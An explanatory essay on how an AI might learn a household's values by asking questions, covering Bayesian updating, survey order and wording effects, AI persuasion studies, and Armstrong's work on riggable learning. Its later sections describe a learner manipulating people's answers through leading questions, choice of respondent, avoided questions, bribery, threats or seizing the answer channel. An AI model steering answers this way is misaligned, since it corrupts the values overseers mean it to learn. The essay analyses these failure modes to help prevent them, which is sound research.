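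Knowledge about people in general can save the learner many questions, but it can also mislead the learner about unusual households. If 90% of households want all three rooms alike, the learner can start with 45% probability on all warm and 45% on all cool. If a household that wants only the nursery warm then correctly answers no about the bedroom, the learner would put 90% on all cool and about 3% on the correct model after that first answer.

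A forum post, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, goes further and argues that an AI can learn human values only if they come down to a few underlying dimensions. Using a formula for learning from demonstrations, not from questions, it estimates that values with a thousand dimensions would take 20 billion or more demonstrations to learn. With ten dimensions, the number falls by a factor of about 200. The post expresses little confidence in these numbers, but it suggests a test. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions should stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons. A commenter objects that an AI can have a single internal direction for "elephant" even though one number isn't enough to explain elephants to an alien, and that a scale from bad to good could be just as misleading.

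Language models can also supply the candidates. In the method of Choudhury and colleagues, a language model proposes hypotheses about what the user has in mind, then questions that would distinguish between them. The system estimates how much information each question would provide and asks the best one. In the game of 20 Questions, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with simply telling the model to ask good questions. But even GPT-4o regularly suggested hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers, and it became overconfident too early, a problem that worsened as the conversation grew longer. The researchers therefore had to check every hypothesis against all the previous answers and drop the ones that didn't fit.

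The task is harder when a user has several preferences to find. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) gave simulated users one to three hidden preferences and had language models ask one question per turn, which the users answered truthfully. As the number of preferences rose, the models generally succeeded less often and took more turns. The type of question may also matter. In a preliminary user study, *When and How to Ask* (2026) had people choose among possible replies from a recommendation system. They mostly preferred questions about general features early in the conversation, but no single type of question suited every stage.

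*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments to learn preferences from real people. The researchers registered their plan in advance and recruited 388 participants, who each spent five minutes on one of three tasks: conveying which articles they liked, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what makes an email address valid. Some answered questions from GPT-4, while others labelled ready-made examples or wrote a description of their views. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgments on 16 new articles, 28 new stories about bread or 54 new addresses.

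Open-ended questions did better than the older methods for articles and email addresses. For the moral question, they only matched a description people wrote themselves, which is a little discouraging for a design meant to learn values. People generally found yes-or-no questions less demanding than writing a description. But participants could add as much detail as they liked to their answers, so that part of the experiment did not test one-bit answers.

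Li and colleagues also looked for signs that the questions had changed people's views. For each test case, the share of participants who said yes was about the same after talking to GPT-4 as after writing a description. This suggests that the questions didn't shift the whole group in one direction, but individual shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out, which matters if the learner is interviewing a single household.

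### Earlier work with robots and reward functions

Researchers had worked out much of the method before language models could ask questions. Bıyık and colleagues studied robots that learn a person's preferences by showing two movements and asking which is better. A popular rule, volume removal, chose the pair whose answer was expected to remove the most probability from the candidate models of those preferences, before the remaining probabilities were rescaled to sum to one. The researchers proved that two identical movements get the highest score under this rule, although the answer would reveal nothing. The rule worked in practice because the search for the highest-scoring pair usually stopped at a lower-scoring pair that was more informative.

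They compared it with information gain in four simulated tasks, including driving a car and reaching past obstacles, using 100 randomly generated sets of preferences. Information gain learned faster in all four. They then tested both methods with people, 15 in two of the simulations and 12 with a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order, and found the information-gain questions easier. In the two simulations, people also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. Bıyık and colleagues say the main limit is the accuracy of their model of human choice.

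Mindermann and colleagues used questions to resolve cases like Alice's. Their system asks her to choose between reward functions that would pick different flights, neither of which is the best on the list. Her choice can reveal how much she dislikes flying overnight. The experiments used flight booking and a small grid world with hot and cold objects. In most of them, the system started with a million candidate reward functions and asked 20 questions, and the researchers measured its regret in 100 new environments. Well-chosen questions led to clearly lower regret than random ones. However, the answers came from simulated people who made mistakes at exactly the rate the learner assumed, so its response model was perfect. A learner questioning real people can't count on that.

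### When no value model is right

Suppose the household wants the bedroom warm until midnight and cool afterwards. None of the eight models describes this preference. The learner asks about the bedroom twenty times in different ways. The household says yes twelve times, when it is thinking of the evening, and no eight times, when it is thinking of the early morning. Under the response model, each no cancels a yes, and each of the four remaining yeses multiplies the odds by nine. The learner ends up with odds of 6,561 to 1 that the household wants the bedroom warm all night. More questions with the same mixture of answers would make the learner even more confident.

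Given enough answers, Bayes' rule will generally settle on the model whose predictions come closest to what people say, however far off that is.

Mindermann and colleagues saw this happen in an experiment where the simulated person cared about combinations of features, but the learner's candidate reward functions only added up features one by one. The learner ended with little uncertainty and high regret in new environments. When they gave it candidates that included combinations, it did well even though its questions still dealt only with simple sums, so the earlier failure came from the list of candidates rather than the questions.

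The household's answers do contain a warning. If the household wanted the bedroom warm all night and answered wrongly 10% of the time, it would give about two noes in twenty answers, and eight or more in only about one of every 2,400 interviews. Designers can add this check to the update with a ninth model, "other," which predicts yes and no as equally likely for every question. If "other" started with a probability of 5%, it would reach 97% after the twenty answers, alerting the learner that something was wrong.

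The "other" model needs a long interview to work. If the learner asks only once about each room, every possible set of answers fits one of the eight models perfectly, and "other" stays at exactly 5%. Only overlapping questions can expose a bad fit, and a short interview has few of them. Some gaps won't show up at all. For example, if a household says yes every time because a grandmother is staying for the month, its answers won't reveal that it wants a cool bedroom once she leaves. The "other" model also can't distinguish a household with unusual wishes from one that is answering carelessly.

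If "other" wins, the learner has no usable value model to pass on, because a model that makes no predictions about people can't rank actions. The learner could make no decision, but the heating would still be on or off in the meantime, so whoever chose the default setting has in effect chosen a value model for the household without asking it any questions.

Designers could also make the list longer. Identifying one model among a million takes about 20 bits of information, or at least 38 questions if 10% of the answers are wrong, and nobody is likely to read all the models beforehand. Having a language model invent new candidates during the interview, as Choudhury and colleagues do, might help with the gaps, but it would remove a safeguard, since people could no longer inspect every value model before the learner might select it.

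A designer could also test the chosen model before anything acts on it. Brown and colleagues prove that checking whether a robot shares a person's values can take fewer questions than learning those values. Their strongest results assume that the person can write down an exact reward function and that the robot acts rationally on its own. A household that could write down such a function would have little need for the interview. They also offer approximate tests for people who can only say which of two outcomes they prefer.

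The household could look at the settings and object if they seem wrong, but answering questions may make people worse at checking them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people evaluate an AI's recommendations for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock or renting a flat. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences for each decision. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement shown on the screen, for instance by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week. People who had answered questions reviewed each recommendation for an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 60% of recommendations unchanged, compared with 46%.

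Some of that extra acceptance was justified, because the recommendations followed the preferences people had just given. But these people also accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations, compared with 39% in the other group. They were more likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision that a question had covered (60%) than in a part no question had covered (43%). If the same holds for heating, a household that has just answered a question about the nursery would be less likely to notice that the nursery setting is wrong.

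## How far answers depend on the way a question is put

In 1948, American pollsters asked people two questions about press freedom. One was whether the United States should let in communist reporters, and the other was whether a communist country such as Russia should let in American ones. Some people heard the questions in one order and some in the other. Armstrong gives the results in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, a forum post:

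| Whose reporters | Agreed when this question came first | Agreed when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Communist reporters in the United States | 36% | 73% |
| American reporters in the Soviet Union | 90% | 66% |

Armstrong dates the experiment to 1950, when the survey researchers Hyman and Sheatsley published it. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, date it to 1948 and give the lowest figure as 37%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 36% of people would have answered differently about communist reporters if the questions had come in the other order.

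The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness. People find it awkward to claim a right for their own side while refusing it to the other, so their answer to the first question affects their answer to the second. For example, a family asked whether its lodger should have a heater might say no, but it might say yes if the learner had just asked whether the family should have one.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the reporter experiment in 1980 and found a considerably smaller effect. Smith reanalysed their data in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*. By his counts, about 57% of people would admit communist reporters when that question came first and 76% when it came second. For American reporters, the figures were about 83% and 66%. (The column headings in his table seem to be switched, so these figures follow his text.) The gap for communist reporters was about 19 points,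 down from 36 in the original experiment. *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* (Schuman and Presser, 2006) archives data from more than 200 such experiments in 34 surveys.

Stark and colleagues retested two other classic order effects between 2013 and 2015, with 25,640 people in 12 countries. In 1947, 14% of Americans would let businesses give money to political campaigns when asked about businesses first, and 24% would when asked about labour unions first. In the new surveys, the same change of order added only four to six percentage points in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

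The second effect replicated better. In 1979, 61% of Americans thought abortion should be legal for a married woman who wants no more children. Only 48% thought so if they had just been asked about abortion in cases where the baby is likely to have a serious defect. Support also fell in 12 of the 14 new samples, by 3 to 21 points. The order of the questions barely affected answers to the one about the defect. More educated people were just as susceptible as others to both effects.

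Wording has similar effects. In 1984, 1985 and 1986, the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, tested different names for the same kinds of government spending. The names made a consistent difference in all three years, and again the effect was not limited to less educated people or to people with unstable opinions. In the best-known example, people are much more willing to spend money on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare."

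The order of the options can also affect the answer. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (2005) examines spoken questions with two possible answers. People sometimes lean towards the option they heard last, especially when the question encourages them to wait for both options before deciding. A heating system that speaks might therefore count more households as thrifty if it asks "warm or cool?" rather than "cool or warm?"

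### People without a settled view

An earlier question can affect people differently depending on how they answered it. In Smith's analysis, nearly everyone who would admit communist reporters would also demand access for American ones, whichever question came first. The order mattered to people who would keep communists out. Of these, 40% still wanted Russia to admit American reporters if they had answered that question first, but only 22% did if they had just refused the communists. (The comparison is rough, because the order also changed who ended up in the group.)

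Smith found a similar pattern in a Chicago telephone survey about welfare. Among people who strongly agreed that the government is responsible for its citizens' wellbeing, 78% supported more welfare spending just after answering questions about that responsibility, compared with 53% just after answering questions about economic self-reliance. Among people who agreed less, the gap was ten points instead of 25.

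The most informative experiment on people without a settled view measured confidence in big companies. Before asking about companies, interviewers read some people six gloomy statements about society, such as that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer. Among people who agreed with three of the six, 33% had a great deal of confidence in companies if they had not heard the statements first, compared with 10% if they had. Among people who agreed with none, the statements seemed to raise that share from 40% to 51%, although the group was small. An average over everyone would hide part of the effect, because confidence rose in some groups and fell in others.

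Smith had expected the people at the gloomy end to move most, but the people in the middle did. He suspected that many in the middle had no fixed attitude and formed one from whatever the interviewer had just read out. To check this, he looked for signs that they were less interested or less informed. In a similar experiment on taxes and spending, 33% of the middle group were non-voters, compared with 22% of everyone. In the experiment on companies, he found no such difference. In *Conditional Order Effects* (1982), an earlier version of the analysis, Smith calls his explanation plausible but unproven.

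This means that one correction per question would not be enough for a learner. The same question about the bill could push one household towards thrift, push another towards warmth and leave a third unchanged, depending on what each had said a minute earlier.

### When the mistake repeats itself

A learner can overcome random mistakes in the answers by asking more questions, but this doesn't help if the questions are leading, meaning their wording or position pushes the answer one way whatever the person values.

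In an invented example, a household prefers a cool bedroom and a lower bill. The learner gives the warmth and thrift models 50% each, and its response model assumes that households answer wrongly 10% of the time, at random. It asks, "Would you like your bedroom lovely and warm tonight?" The question doesn't mention the bill. Suppose that 80% of thrift households say yes, and that those same households would say yes every time. The table compares this with a neutral question that thrift households get wrong 10% of the time, at random, as the response model assumes.

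| Times asked | Neutral question: learner picks the wrong model | Leading question: learner picks the wrong model | Learner's confidence if every answer is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 80% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 80% | 99.998% |

Repeating the neutral question makes the learner more accurate and more confident, while repeating the leading question increases only its confidence. The learner counts every repeated answer as new evidence, as it does when a household misunderstands the word "warm."

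A leading question does much less harm if the response model describes its effect correctly. Suppose the designers find that 95% of warmth households and 80% of thrift households say yes to the "lovely and warm" question. A yes should then raise the probability of the warmth model only from 50% to 54%. A no would be far more informative, lowering it to 20%. The learner would also have to know that repeating the question adds no information.

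These percentages are hard to find out. The reporter effect shrank by about half in three decades, and the abortion effect ranged from nothing in Japan to 21 points in Germany. Smith quotes another survey researcher's complaint that no general theory predicts when order effects will occur. Stark and colleagues have since proposed a necessary condition for each of their two effects. For the abortion effect, people must think that a likely defect in the baby is a much better reason for abortion than not wanting more children. But the effect also appeared in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, which did not meet that condition. A designer probably could not use this kind of theory to work out the bias of a new question about nurseries.

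### How far AI-written messages move people

Survey researchers usually try not to influence the answers. Several recent studies have measured what happens when an AI tries to change people's minds, and the amount it writes clearly affects the results.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and others, has the shortest persuasive texts. People in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, then either read one 200-word message from an AI or had a conversation with it. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) further than its message did, and one with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points (52%) further. These figures imply that a message moved people about seven points and a conversation about ten.

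In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied longer exchanges with newer models. AI systems and human persuaders each argued for one of ten British policies in text conversations, which typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The AI systems moved people 13.9 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and had done about eight hours of paid research, moved people 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did. Of the people who had opposed a policy beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to an AI.

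The researchers also made some of the AI systems write at a human pace, with messages of about 55 words instead of 294 and a wait of about a minute and a half before each. These limits made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive, a loss of less than a third of its effect even though its messages were about four fifths shorter. It then did no better than the debaters did after extra coaching. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims was closely correlated with how far people's views moved. Accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well.

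None of these studies tested a one-line question. An interview of twenty questions, each as long as the learner's first question about the bedroom, would total 240 words, which is more than the single message in the earlier study, but it would contain hardly any claims. "Would you pay a pound more a night for a warm bedroom?" gives the household no new fact or argument. If people are persuaded mostly by claims, a carefully written menu should persuade them much less than these conversations did, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. This would not apply to a question that makes a claim, such as "Did you know that cold bedrooms cause mould?"

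An AI may also change people's opinions without being told to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people talked aloud with a language model, and their opinions shifted even when the model had no instructions to persuade. In that condition, the effect was stronger for people who had initially disagreed with the model. This is a reason to worry even about a learner that is not designed to influence anyone. However, a learner limited to a fixed menu has fewer ways to reveal its own view than a model in open conversation.

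People's stated views after persuasion may also be a poor guide to their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation. The combinations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. For example, instructing the AI to give information about the issue raised support for a petition more than other instructions did, but was about equally effective at getting people to sign it.

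Persuasion also fades. In the study with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people five to ten months later, an effect of 12.9 points had dropped to 1.9. This is good news for political debate but helps the household very little, because the learner selects a value model on the evening of the interview, and an answer only has to last a few minutes to affect the result. By spring, the household might have returned to its old opinion while the controller was still acting on the one it gave in the interview.

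The old survey experiments seem more relevant to one-line questions than the new studies of persuasion. In 1948, a single earlier question, with no argument in it, changed the answers of at least a third of Americans. The survey experiments count people who say yes, while the persuasion studies average ratings, so the results don't show that question order has a stronger effect than argument. But they do suggest that a designer who has removed every argument from the menu still has to do most of the work of keeping the way a question is put from influencing the answers.

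### Explaining answers that contradict each other

Suppose a household says yes to "Would you like your bedroom lovely and warm tonight?" and no to "Would you pay a pound more a night for a warm bedroom?" The learner has to account for both answers, and its conclusion will depend on how rational it assumes people are.

Armstrong describes the worst case with his usual example of cake and death. An AI doesn't know which of the two people value. If it asks a dull question, people say "cake," but it can also phrase a question so seductively that they say "death." No simple ranking of cake and death fits both answers. A learner that assumes people are rational can still find a utility function that fits, by letting the ranking depend on the question:

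U(cake, dull question) > U(death, dull question)

U(death, seductive question) > U(cake, seductive question)

According to this function, people value cake if they heard the dull question and death if they heard the seductive one. The function fits every answer so far and will keep predicting answers correctly. Armstrong calls the problem "overfitting" the utility function. In statistics, a model overfits when it treats accidental details of the data as part of the pattern, and here the accidental detail is the wording of the question. A learner could conclude that a household values warmth on evenings when somebody has asked about comfort, and thrift when somebody has asked about money. It could then produce either preference by choosing which question to ask.

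Armstrong thinks the problem can't be fixed by telling the learner that its own questions aren't part of the world people have preferences about. A question, once asked, is a vibration in the air like any other sound, and people have good reason to care about some sounds. If somebody calls out that the baby is shivering, the household really does want the nursery warmer than it did a minute ago. A learner that ignored everything people had just heard would miss this change.

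He concludes that the AI must know that people are irrational, recognise this case as an example, and have sound principles for deciding what to ask. He thinks an AI that learned such principles early enough might avoid the problem, but designers can't assume that every AI will.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), by Armstrong and Mindermann, argues that a person's behaviour, together with a preference for simple explanations, is not enough to separate what the person values from the ways in which the person is irrational. For example, "it wants to save money but gets carried away by the word 'lovely'" is a much shorter description of a household than a separate preference for every possible wording, but by this argument its simplicity is not enough to establish that it is correct.

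The household's two answers give a small, invented illustration of the difficulty:

| What the household values | How it answers questions | "Lovely and warm?" | "A pound more?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | It panics when anyone mentions money | Yes | No |
| Thrift | It forgets the bill when nobody mentions it | Yes | No |
| Whichever the question brings up | Rationally | Yes | No |

All of these explanations fit the answers, and none is obviously simpler than the others. To choose between them, someone has to add an assumption, such as that people answer more truthfully when a question states the cost. That sounds sensible for heating, but it is harder to defend for other questions, because some people think price should not affect a decision about a sick child. The assumption goes into the response model before the household answers anything, and the interview cannot test it.

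### Whether there is a preference to find

All this assumes that the household has a true preference behind its inconsistent answers. Armstrong doubts that most people in the reporter experiment had one. He supposes that some firmly believed in a free press or in national security, while the rest were mildly attached to both and the first question brought one to mind more strongly than the other. He calls such values underdetermined. He thinks asking which answer was real is like asking whether Argentina really won the 1986 World Cup, though a reader objected that the World Cup question has a straightforward answer.

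Armstrong expects people to be most changeable on matters they have thought about least, which may be why the inconsistency doesn't bother them. He thinks opinions are even less settled on future political issues than on present ones, since nobody has heard of the future ones yet. But a casual opinion can harden if somebody attacks it, and may then become part of how people see themselves, even though they could easily have ended up on the other side.

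On this view, a question can help both the AI and the person learn about the person's preferences, and it can also lead the person to form new ones. Armstrong thinks these effects can't be cleanly separated. He also thinks people need to form new preferences, because their existing ones are too messy and incomplete to guide a powerful AI. If he is right, there is no clear line between manipulating people and helping them make up their minds.

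A steady answer doesn't show that the preference existed before the question. Suppose the learner asks a couple, "Do you want the nursery warm?" and they say yes. They may have settled this last week, in which case their answer reveals a preference. They may realise as they answer that they had always assumed it. Or they may never have thought about it, say yes because it sounds kind, and buy thinner blankets the next day, after which they do want a warm nursery. In all three cases, the learner could ask again a month later and get the same answer.

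A reader who disagreed with Armstrong argued that this matters less than Armstrong supposed. The reader imagined a person who labels situations by how good they are, and an ordinary algorithm that fits a curve to the labels. The result depends only on the labels, so it makes no difference whether the person discovered a preference while labelling or invented one. The AI can act on its best current guess and stay open to changes people make later.

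This account describes the algorithm's inputs fairly but leaves out what influenced the person's answers. If the wording of a question produced the label, the algorithm will learn the effect of that wording very accurately. The advice to stay open to later changes is also hard to apply to this design, because the learner outputs one value model and stops.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell say they believe that a question can have a right answer even when a person is unable to give it. One could define that answer as the one the person would give after learning about their own biases, with all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. But Irving and Askell are not sure the idea is well defined for real people, because moral judgments come from a messy combination of many parts of the brain, and reasoning plays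 only a limited role. Removing a person's errors may not leave a perfectly rational person.

In Armstrong's view, designers will have to choose how to settle underdetermined values, and the choice cannot be neutral. He asks whether the way people behave when drunk reveals their true values, and replies by asking whether we want it to. Respecting drunken values would itself be a decision, and people would probably make it while sober. The designers of a question menu make a similar choice when they decide whether to mention the bill.

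### Brief hypotheticals

Armstrong has also proposed a way to use this material. He starts from partial preferences, each of which is a simple comparison, such as preferring a warm nursery to a cool one, together with the picture of the world the person had in mind when making it. He treats answers to brief hypotheticals, such as "If the baby had a cold, would you heat the nursery?", as evidence of these preferences. Keeping the hypotheticals brief should help, because a long story would give the AI more chances to change the person's mind before asking the question. The proposal then combines the partial preferences into one utility function, giving priority to people's views about their own preferences.

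Armstrong's proposal, like the overfitted utility function, records each preference along with its circumstances. When two answers contradict each other, the overfitted function accepts both, and which one applies depends on how the question is put. Under Armstrong's proposal, a more general view held by the household could settle the contradiction, for instance that the baby's warmth should not depend on money.

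One critic, who liked the proposal better than most, suspected that the hard part is hidden in its first step. To record a partial preference, the AI has to know what the person was picturing, which takes a good understanding of how people think. A yes or no isn't enough, because the household that agrees to heat the nursery may be imagining one night or the whole winter. The critic also had little faith in people's general views about their preferences, because people often make general statements that would be disastrous if anyone acted on them.

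The same critic went further, doubting that people can reliably tell an AI what they value through text, even with prompting. People want to keep a good opinion of themselves, so they may say foolish things about remote situations. They can also sound certain about questions that are too hard for them. A learner that asks about whatever it is least sure of could come to favour these questions and treat the answers as strong evidence. Smith's results give this some support, since the people who moved most were often in the middle and may have had no firm view. A learner that looks for close decisions may find many such people.

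The reader who proposed fitting a curve replied that people do something similar when they visit a foreign country. If they make an honest effort, they come to understand what the inhabitants value, although no two brains store ideas in the same way. The critic granted this, but thought that a good visitor does it by learning the local concepts, and that someone who saw only snippets of behaviour and couldn't discuss values would do much worse. A learner with a menu of short questions falls between the two, since it can ask about values but can't discuss them.

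### Testing the questions on people

Irving and Askell think much of this needs to be tested by experiment. They expect some ways of asking to produce better answers than others, because they interact differently with people's biases. Direct questions, such as "Do you prefer A or B?", probably draw mostly on quick judgment. People might answer more accurately if they first heard a relevant argument and then chose in light of it. Such experiments don't have to wait for better AI, because a person can play the part of the machine. Designing them takes expertise, which is why Irving and Askell want social scientists to work on AI safety.

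Their suggestion about arguments is hard to reconcile with short questions. An argument might correct a household's first impulse, but somebody has to choose which argument it hears, and the studies by Hackenburg and others show how much a few paragraphs can change people's views. We would need an experiment to find out whether the gain in accuracy is worth the extra influence.

A basic experiment would be easy to run for the heating menu. A researcher would read one version of a question to half of a group and another version to the other half, then compare the answers. The smaller the bias the designers want to detect, the more people they would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55%, at the usual level of statistical significance, they would need about 1,600 people for each version. Testing two versions of all thousand questions would take 3.2 million answers,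 or 32,000 people answering a hundred questions each.

That survey would be large but feasible. Testing every pair of questions in both orders would take about 1.6 billion short interviews, which is too many. Designers would have to guess which pairs are likely to interfere with each other, such as a question about the baby followed by one about the bill, and test those.

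## When the AI gains by steering the answers

Until now, wording and order have biased answers by accident, because designers overlooked an effect or couldn't measure it. A learner that can predict people's answers could also use these effects deliberately if it benefits when one value model wins. Steering means choosing questions to produce particular answers rather than to learn what people value.

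According to Armstrong, motivated value selection arises because any capable agent predicts what it will observe next. An agent about to ask its programmer "Should I do action A?" has some idea whether it will hear yes or no. If its current values favour the answer it doesn't expect, it may rephrase the question or not ask at all. Designers can't prevent this by giving the agent no initial values, because it would then have no motivation to do anything, including learn.

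He lists several ways an agent that learns its values by asking could steer the answers. It could choose whom to ask, wait until a person is tired, or use a word in a sense the person doesn't share. It could also pick its examples. Most people react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person and to pushing somebody in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that has to generalise from simple cases could ask about whichever one leads to the conclusion it gains from. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and answer its own questions. A fixed menu and a fixed schedule prevent most of this, but they don't stop the agent from choosing its examples. A learner that gains from warmth could still ask about the nursery instead of the spare room.

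### Questions an agent avoids

In Armstrong's cake-or-death case, an agent is split 50–50 on whether cake or death is the right thing to value, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it never asks which is right, it causes the deaths, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 under its mixed values. If it asks, it has a 50% chance of hearing each answer and will act on the one it hears. In the naive version, the agent judges those later actions by its current mixed values. A cake is then worth 0.5 and three deaths 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average, and the agent doesn't ask. The second version corrects this design error by using the values the agent will have after hearing the answer. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

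A subtler version of the problem remains after the error is corrected. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake." Asking is now worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Its values remain split, even though it knows the answer, because they change only when somebody actually answers. If cakes had been easier to make, the agent would have given up some value to get the answer.

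### A leading question, worked through

The same motive can affect the wording of a question. In an invented example, there is a 90% chance that people want cake and a 10% chance that they want death. Satisfying the cake model is worth 1 and satisfying the death model is worth 3. The learner can ask a neutral question, which always reveals what people want, or a leading one, which gets the answer "death" 80% of the time, whatever they want.

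Suppose the learner takes any answer as the truth. Its expected scores are:

Neutral: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

Leading: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6

The learner therefore asks the leading question. This is worth only 0.42 when measured by what people actually want, because the learner will usually kill people who wanted cake. Baking a cake without asking anything would have been worth 0.9.

Now suppose the learner knows that the answer to the leading question gives no information about what people want. After asking it, the learner would still think it 90% likely that people want cake, and its best action would be to bake one, for an expected payoff of 0.9. The neutral question is still worth 1.2, so the learner asks that instead. The payoffs and the people are the same in both cases, so the learner loses its motive to mislead only because the rule for interpreting answers has changed.

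### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a process is really learning. In his forum post *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to know which side of a coin lying on a rock will be showing in two hours. In one hour, the agent may look at the coin, and it may turn the coin over before putting it back. It starts at 50–50 and will end up believing whatever it last sees. This looks like a prior and an update, even though the agent can choose which side will be showing.

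Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define the difference for an agent that learns its reward function while already trying to maximise it. They call any rule a learning process if it gives each candidate reward function a probability, based on the complete history of the agent's actions and observations. Let e(h) be the average of the candidates after history h, weighted by those probabilities. The process is unriggable if

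Σ_h P(h | g, π) × e(h)

comes out the same for every policy π, meaning every way the agent might choose its actions, whatever has happened so far (g). If some policy changes the result, the process is riggable. An agent with an unriggable process can still change its mind a great deal, but it can't choose its actions so as to push the average conclusion one way.

Being uninfluenceable is a stronger condition. It requires a fixed rule P(R | μ) that links reward functions to environments, such that

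P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here R is a reward function and μ is an environment, which is a full description of how the world would respond to anything the agent did. The agent uses its history only to work out which environment it is in, and its actions cannot change which reward function goes with that environment.

Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking is easier and pays a reward of 10, while medicine pays 1. The child's rule stays the same throughout, yet its classification depends on what the child already believes about the parents:

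| What the child believes | The learning process is |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable |

In the last case, the child determines its career by choosing whom to ask. This is a problem for a learner that interviews a household, because it learns more about the household with every answer and may become able to predict who will say what. A rule that prevents steering at the start may therefore no longer prevent it by the tenth question.

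By these definitions, a learner that takes every answer as the truth has a riggable learning process in the cake-or-death example. It ends up with the death model 10% of the time if it asks the neutral question and 80% of the time if it asks the leading one, so it can change the average by choosing which to ask. The learner that discounts the leading question ends up at 10% on average whichever question it asks. Its process is also uninfluenceable, provided that what people want was settled before anyone asked.

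### Accepting a sure loss

An agent with a riggable process may accept a penalty that lowers its score under every candidate reward function. Armstrong and colleagues show this by subtracting 1 from the child's reward for asking the mother, whichever career wins. The child knows she will say banker. Asking her brings 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father brings 1, so the child asks her, although the penalty lowers its score under both reward functions.

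The learner in the cake-or-death example would do the same. If the leading question upset people, and that was a loss of 0.5 under both value models, the question would still score 2.1 against 1.2. The learner would accept any loss up to 1.4.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent never accepts a sure loss if it maximises the value of an unriggable process. A riggable process doesn't always lead to such a loss. If the father had been the one to say "banker", the child would have asked him and avoided the penalty by luck. But Armstrong and colleagues also prove that for every riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy accepts a sure loss.

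They also trained agents on a small grid, with money to the north of the start, a stethoscope to the south, and a parent on either side. Each step cost 0.1. For comparison, they trained other agents for which the mother's answer was correct by definition, whether or not the agent heard it. An ordinary agent that knew the mother would say banker still walked over to hear it, and earned 9.5 instead of 9.9. When both parents would say doctor, the ordinary agent avoided them and took the money. Its reward function stayed an even mixture of the two careers, under which it scored 4.9. Under the reward function that both parents would have named, it scored −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

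A learner that can only ask questions can't leave the household, but it could use up its questions on things that don't matter. If the designers have it hand over its whole set of probabilities when the interview is inconclusive, then an inconclusive interview is another result it might prefer.

A rule that sounds careful can make it easier for an AI to steer the answers. Armstrong imagines two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth, and an AI that is trying to learn whether people prefer cake or death. One rule is to ask either guard at random and take the answer as the truth. Another is to accept an answer as the truth only after the AI is certain which guard is truthful. The AI can rig the second rule. If it predicts that the truthful guard will say "cake" and death is easier to provide, it can stop just short of certainty, or use the time to force a different answer.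 It can't rig the first rule this way, although what it learns may be of little use.

### Passing the test without learning the right thing

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the reverse is nearly true. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process leads to the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable one if the set of possible environments is large enough. However, the equivalent uninfluenceable process can be odd. For the child whose parents answer independently, one of its reward functions is 1.5 times the banking reward minus half the medicine reward.

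The difference between the two conditions can matter in practice. Suppose the designers of the cake-or-death learner replace the leading question with one so garbled that people answer at random and say "death" 10% of the time. The learner can now ask only this question or the neutral one. If it takes every answer as the truth, both score 1.2, and choosing between them doesn't change the average conclusion, so the process passes the unriggable test. But if the neutral question carries even a slightly larger penalty, the learner will prefer the garbled one. The garbled question is worth 0.84 when judged by what people actually want, less than baking a cake without asking.

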